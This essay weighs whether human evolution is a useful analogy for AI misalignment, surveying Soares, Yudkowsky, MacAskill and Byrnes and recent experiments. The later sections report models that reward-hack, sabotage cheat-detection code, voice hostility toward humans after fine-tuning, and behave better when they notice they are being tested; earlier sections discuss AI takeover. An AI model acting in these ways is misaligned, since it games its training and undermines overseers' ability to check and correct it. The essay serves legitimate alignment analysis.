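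The reader concluded that we should predict a system's behaviour from the actions that training reinforced, and stop comparing its goals with a "true" goal of the training process. He gave the example of a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze and always put the cheese in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse kept going to the corner. On this view the mouse was consistent, because it did what it had always done.

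That is true, but it wouldn't reassure anyone who wanted the mouse to get the cheese. A mouse with the goal of reaching the cheese and one with the goal of reaching the corner would have behaved identically during training, so the researchers could tell them apart only by changing the maze. A third reader asked what would count as a false prediction on this approach, since anything a system does afterwards can be traced to something that training reinforced. That's a fair worry, and the approach is useful only if we can use it to predict in advance which part of a reinforced behaviour will carry over.

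### Why caring about children doesn't refute the argument

The obvious objection to using humans as a warning is that they do care about children, which is close to caring about fitness. Nate Soares answered it in 2022 by separating three claims:

- Humans don't literally maximise genetic fitness, and they regularly trade it off against other things.
- If an AI's objectives included goodness in the way that human values include fitness, the future wouldn't be particularly good.
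- Niceness isn't something minds acquire by default, so AIs won't share a significant part of the universe with humanity out of a spirit of cooperation.

Soares thinks the first should be uncontroversial and accepts that the second is open to argument. He endorses the third but doesn't argue for it there.

He thinks parental love is compatible with all three. Two goals that lead to the same choices when there are few options can lead to very different ones when there are many, because the best option for one goal is often an extreme case that does badly on the other. Sex and reproduction, for example, went together until people invented contraceptives. Soares imagines AIs inventing "goodness-condoms", which would satisfy whatever drive had made the AIs kind in training but do no good.

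A simple model shows when this should worry us. Suppose an AI system rates every option by its own values and picks the one it rates highest. Suppose its ratings have a correlation of 0.9 with how good the options are for people, and both follow a bell curve. The table gives the average result for people, in standard deviations above an ordinary option.

| Number of options | Best available for people | What people get | Loss |
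|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 0.15 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 0.32 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 4.38 | 0.49 |

As Soares argues, the loss grows with the number of options, and here it triples. But people do much better with a million options than with ten, so a growing mismatch can be harmless, or at least well worth accepting.

If we then add an invention that the AI rates at 10 but that is no better than an ordinary option for people, the AI will choose it and people will get 0, which is worse than when the AI had ten options. Such options are extremely rare when ratings follow a bell curve, but they may not be so rare when the AI can invent new options.

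Contraception lets people satisfy the sex drive without having children. Nobody has found a similar way to satisfy the wish for a child of one's own without passing on genes, since few people who can have a genetic child choose donor eggs or adoption instead. The human case therefore supports Soares for some drives and not for others. Whether a drive keeps serving the target depends less on how close it was at the start than on whether anyone can invent an easy substitute that satisfies the drive but misses the target.

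Soares also discusses a hopeful reply to his second claim. An AI will have to deal with other intelligent beings, who will treat it better if they can understand and trust it. Similar pressures gave humans their sense of fairness, honesty and cooperation, so developers might pass on at least these traits, even if the AI's other interests are strange. He calls this wishful thinking about where human niceness comes from. Without the argument for that, his third claim is the weakest of the three, but the hopeful reply needs one too. A system that people can't threaten or reward doesn't need their trust, so it would have to be nice for some other reason.

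### What if an AI cares a little?

Humans care about having children but don't try to have as many as possible. Perhaps AIs will similarly care about people a little and leave them something. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this hope in *So aren’t humans “aligned” with natural selection after all?* (2025), part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*.

Their main answer is that a partial concern may not last. They expect that what people want will move further from fitness as technology improves, and cite their thought experiment about replacing a child's DNA. They argue that AIs that cared about friendliness as humans care about fitness would eventually find something that did for friendliness what birth control did for reproduction, and would then pursue a pointless imitation of what people meant by it.

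They also consider whether a few AIs in a large and varied population might care about humans, just as a few people may really care about their genes. They accept that some might, but expect this to go mostly badly for humanity. Even if it went better than they expect, with AIs taking almost everything and keeping a few people on a small preserve, they think relying on this would be a very bad plan.

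Even with the human case as a guide, it's hard to say what it would mean for an AI to care about us "a little." Marta, in the running example, cares a great deal about her daughter, and if an AI treated humanity that way, people would do very well. But Marta might have had six children, and her concern for children in general didn't lead her to have the other five. We can't tell from this comparison whether humans would be like the daughter or like the children Marta never had.

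The harm from a partial failure also depends on what the competing goals require. When Marta puts her career ahead of a second child, nobody alive is worse off. An AI system that put other goals ahead of human welfare might need the land, energy and materials that people live on. It could then do far more harm than Marta's choice does, even if it cared about us as much as she cared about having children.

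### How does training differ from evolution?

In a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher William MacAskill wrote that the comparison with evolution is fine for giving a layperson the gist but a bad guide to how difficult the problem is. He listed several advantages that AI developers have over evolution. One is that natural selection wasn't directed at making creatures that would maximise fitness in unfamiliar environments, while developers will be trying to do the equivalent.

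| What developers can do | How selection compares |
|---|---|
| Watch a system in many situations, including ones designed to make it misbehave | It acted only on what happened in the conditions organisms lived in |
| Shape one mind in detail throughout training | It acted on random variations in genomes |
| Look inside a system, to a limited extent | It had no access to motives |
| Train against a general desire to replicate or gain power | It strongly favoured such desires |

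The last difference may be the most important. Ancestors who wanted to spread and to dominate others often left more descendants, which is partly why people are ambitious. An AI system needn't inherit ambition in this way, although one trained to win competitions or make money might learn something like it.

An online essay from 2026 adds that selection shapes a genome, from which a brain develops and then learns for decades, while training directly shapes the finished system. It may be close to impossible to write "maximise your genetic fitness" into a genome so that every adult ends up wanting it, wherever they grow up. If so, selection's failure to do it is very weak evidence about whether developers can give a trained system the goal they intend.

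One defender of the book replied that MacAskill had misread the role of the comparison. In the defender's view, evolution illustrates only that the relationship between a training environment and the preferences it produces is complicated, even within a single training run. The case for extreme difficulty needs further premises: that some complications are hard to spot, that some are hard to fix, and that the worst may appear only after a system has thought and learned for a long time, changed itself, or built a successor. The advantages MacAskill cited help with spotting and fixing problems in general, but he didn't discuss these late ones.

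Another reader objected that the book doesn't carefully distinguish a single training run from the whole process of developing an AI, and that few people would read it that way. That's probably right about the book, but the defender's version is the better argument, and MacAskill's list doesn't include a reply to it. A further comment argues that testing might not help, because a system that could take over the world would have options it had never had before, and developers can't safely provide them in a test. They could pretend to, much as one might tell a man he is emperor of the galaxy to find out how he would behave as one, but a capable system might not believe them.

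The two sides also differ less over the practical danger than this exchange suggests. MacAskill rejects the strong version of the argument from evolution, but in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he called the risk of an AI takeover "high, but not extremely high (e.g. 1%-40%)", and said he had elsewhere estimated it at 1 to 10 per cent. He wants many modest measures to reduce the risk, and thinks it would be extremely valuable to be able to slow AI development down later.

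### A designer who goes away for 100,000 years

Steven Byrnes also thinks natural selection is a poor model of AI training, but he finds a better comparison in the same history. His *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) reviews the dispute. A "sharp left turn" is a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour doesn't.

Byrnes imagines a demigod called Ev who designed humans 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high genetic fitness. She gave them brains that learn throughout life, and innate drives such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food. She tested small groups in Africa, adjusted the design until it worked well, and then left them alone until 2025. Ev corresponds to AI programmers, childhood to training, and an adult human to the trained system. The analogy removes the objection about genomes, because programmers also write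 the learning rules and rewards, and the goals then emerge through learning.

Some human behavior would surprise Ev when she came back. People care intensely about tattoos and the position of Jupiter, and they take drugs to change drives she gave them, such as appetite. She made exploring unfamiliar places rewarding, and that same reward now keeps people indoors playing video games. She could not have foreseen much of this, because humans have changed their environment far more than any other species has.

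Sotala might say that people still have all of Ev's drives. Byrnes agrees, but he thinks she would be astonished by how people live. Whether she would be pleased depends on what she originally wanted, which anyone can make up because she is fictional. Programmers have real preferences, so some of the ways trained AI systems surprise them could be very unpleasant.

Byrnes notes that the surprises, such as ice cream, television and fentanyl, stimulate innate drives more directly than anything Ev had tested. The drives behind people's strongest values, such as love and friendship, have so far been harder to satisfy artificially. He worries that AI companions will change this, and mentions that Character.ai claimed to be handling 20,000 queries a second. The wish for a genetic child is also hard to satisfy artificially, though perhaps only until somebody invents a good enough substitute.

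Byrnes also gives the optimists' case, which is that knowing what you want is usually easier than knowing how to get it. He does not know how to make a super-plague, for example, but he firmly opposes anyone making one. An AI could likewise learn human preferences about things that no human can do, and ask when unsure. The pessimists reply that this works only if the AI's desire to be helpful survives everything it goes on to learn and invent.

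Byrnes thinks much depends on how closely people supervise the system. Ev was absent for 100,000 years, but programmers can stay involved in each step and give their opinion on new options as they appear. If AIs generate ideas, judge them and build on them without people, they will create new conditions for themselves faster than anyone can check. In January 2025, he thought publicly available systems couldn't do this to any significant extent, a judgement that may already be out of date. He ended up mostly pessimistic.

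### What experiments have found

Researchers can now test how trained behaviour carries over to new situations, in systems far more capable than the simulated mouse.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered coding requests with insecure code and didn't warn the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, including that AIs should enslave humans. The original model never did. On a broader set the rate was about 6 per cent, so the selected questions exaggerated the effect. Another version, trained on the same insecure code but with users who said they needed it for a computer security class, showed no such change.

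The control is the most informative part of the experiment because both versions learned to write the same code but seem to have learned different things about the kind of assistant they were. This fits the worry that models with very different motives can all perform well in training. But the drift wasn't unpredictable in the way we would expect from the argument from evolution, since a person who secretly sabotages customers' code might well be malicious in other ways.

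Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied a more realistic case in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating earned a reward. Once it learned to cheat, it began to behave badly in ways the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases. Ordinary safety training with chat-style questions made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when carrying out tasks.

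They also found that when the training instructions told the model cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated nearly all the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. Natural selection never had a similar remedy, because this one depends on the model understanding language and interpreting what it is doing, which bacteria and moths can't do.

Other training carries over to new situations in the way developers want. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI taught two models to read and reason about a set of rules against secretly withholding or distorting information. Across 26 kinds of test that they hadn't used in training, the rate of covert behaviour fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in one model and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in the other. But the trained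 models also noticed more often that they were in a test, and the researchers found that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear when a model thinks its actions have real consequences.

### Does direct evidence replace the comparison?

The 2026 essay that contrasts genomes with finished systems also argues that comparisons with evolution are now obsolete. In 2005, it says, a broad comparison may have been a reasonable part of a best guess about AI, but researchers can now observe how training generalises, and even poor evidence of that kind is much better than an analogy. Similarly, nobody with good information about the armies in a particular war would estimate its casualties from the average of all past wars.

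For present systems this seems clearly right. The experiments give rates, identify causes and allow researchers to test remedies, while human history is a single case that nobody can rerun. Nobody could have learned from evolution that training a model to write insecure code does not harm its character if a student asks for the code. The argument also doesn't need evolution. Another defender of the book restated it as the claim that training for success tends to produce minds with many complicated internal drives that happen to balance out in a way that produces success. He added that current models often behave oddly, and that developers' fixes can fail as soon as a user switches to Portuguese.

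However, no experiment has tested a system that could invent new technology on its own and knew that nobody could stop it. The humans who left Africa would have passed many tests of whether they pursued fitness, but later options such as contraception changed the results. I'd use the experiments to estimate how often current training goes wrong, and the human case mainly as a reason not to treat good behavior under supervision as proof of what a much freer system would do.

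That reason has limits too, because most humans still wanted children after an enormous change in their conditions. This is some evidence that a drive can survive new options if its target is specific and hard to fake. A developer could therefore check whether a system values people's actual welfare or only signs of it, such as approval and high ratings. Those signs are much easier to fake, and an AI that wanted only them would be more like a person who wants sex than one who wants a child.
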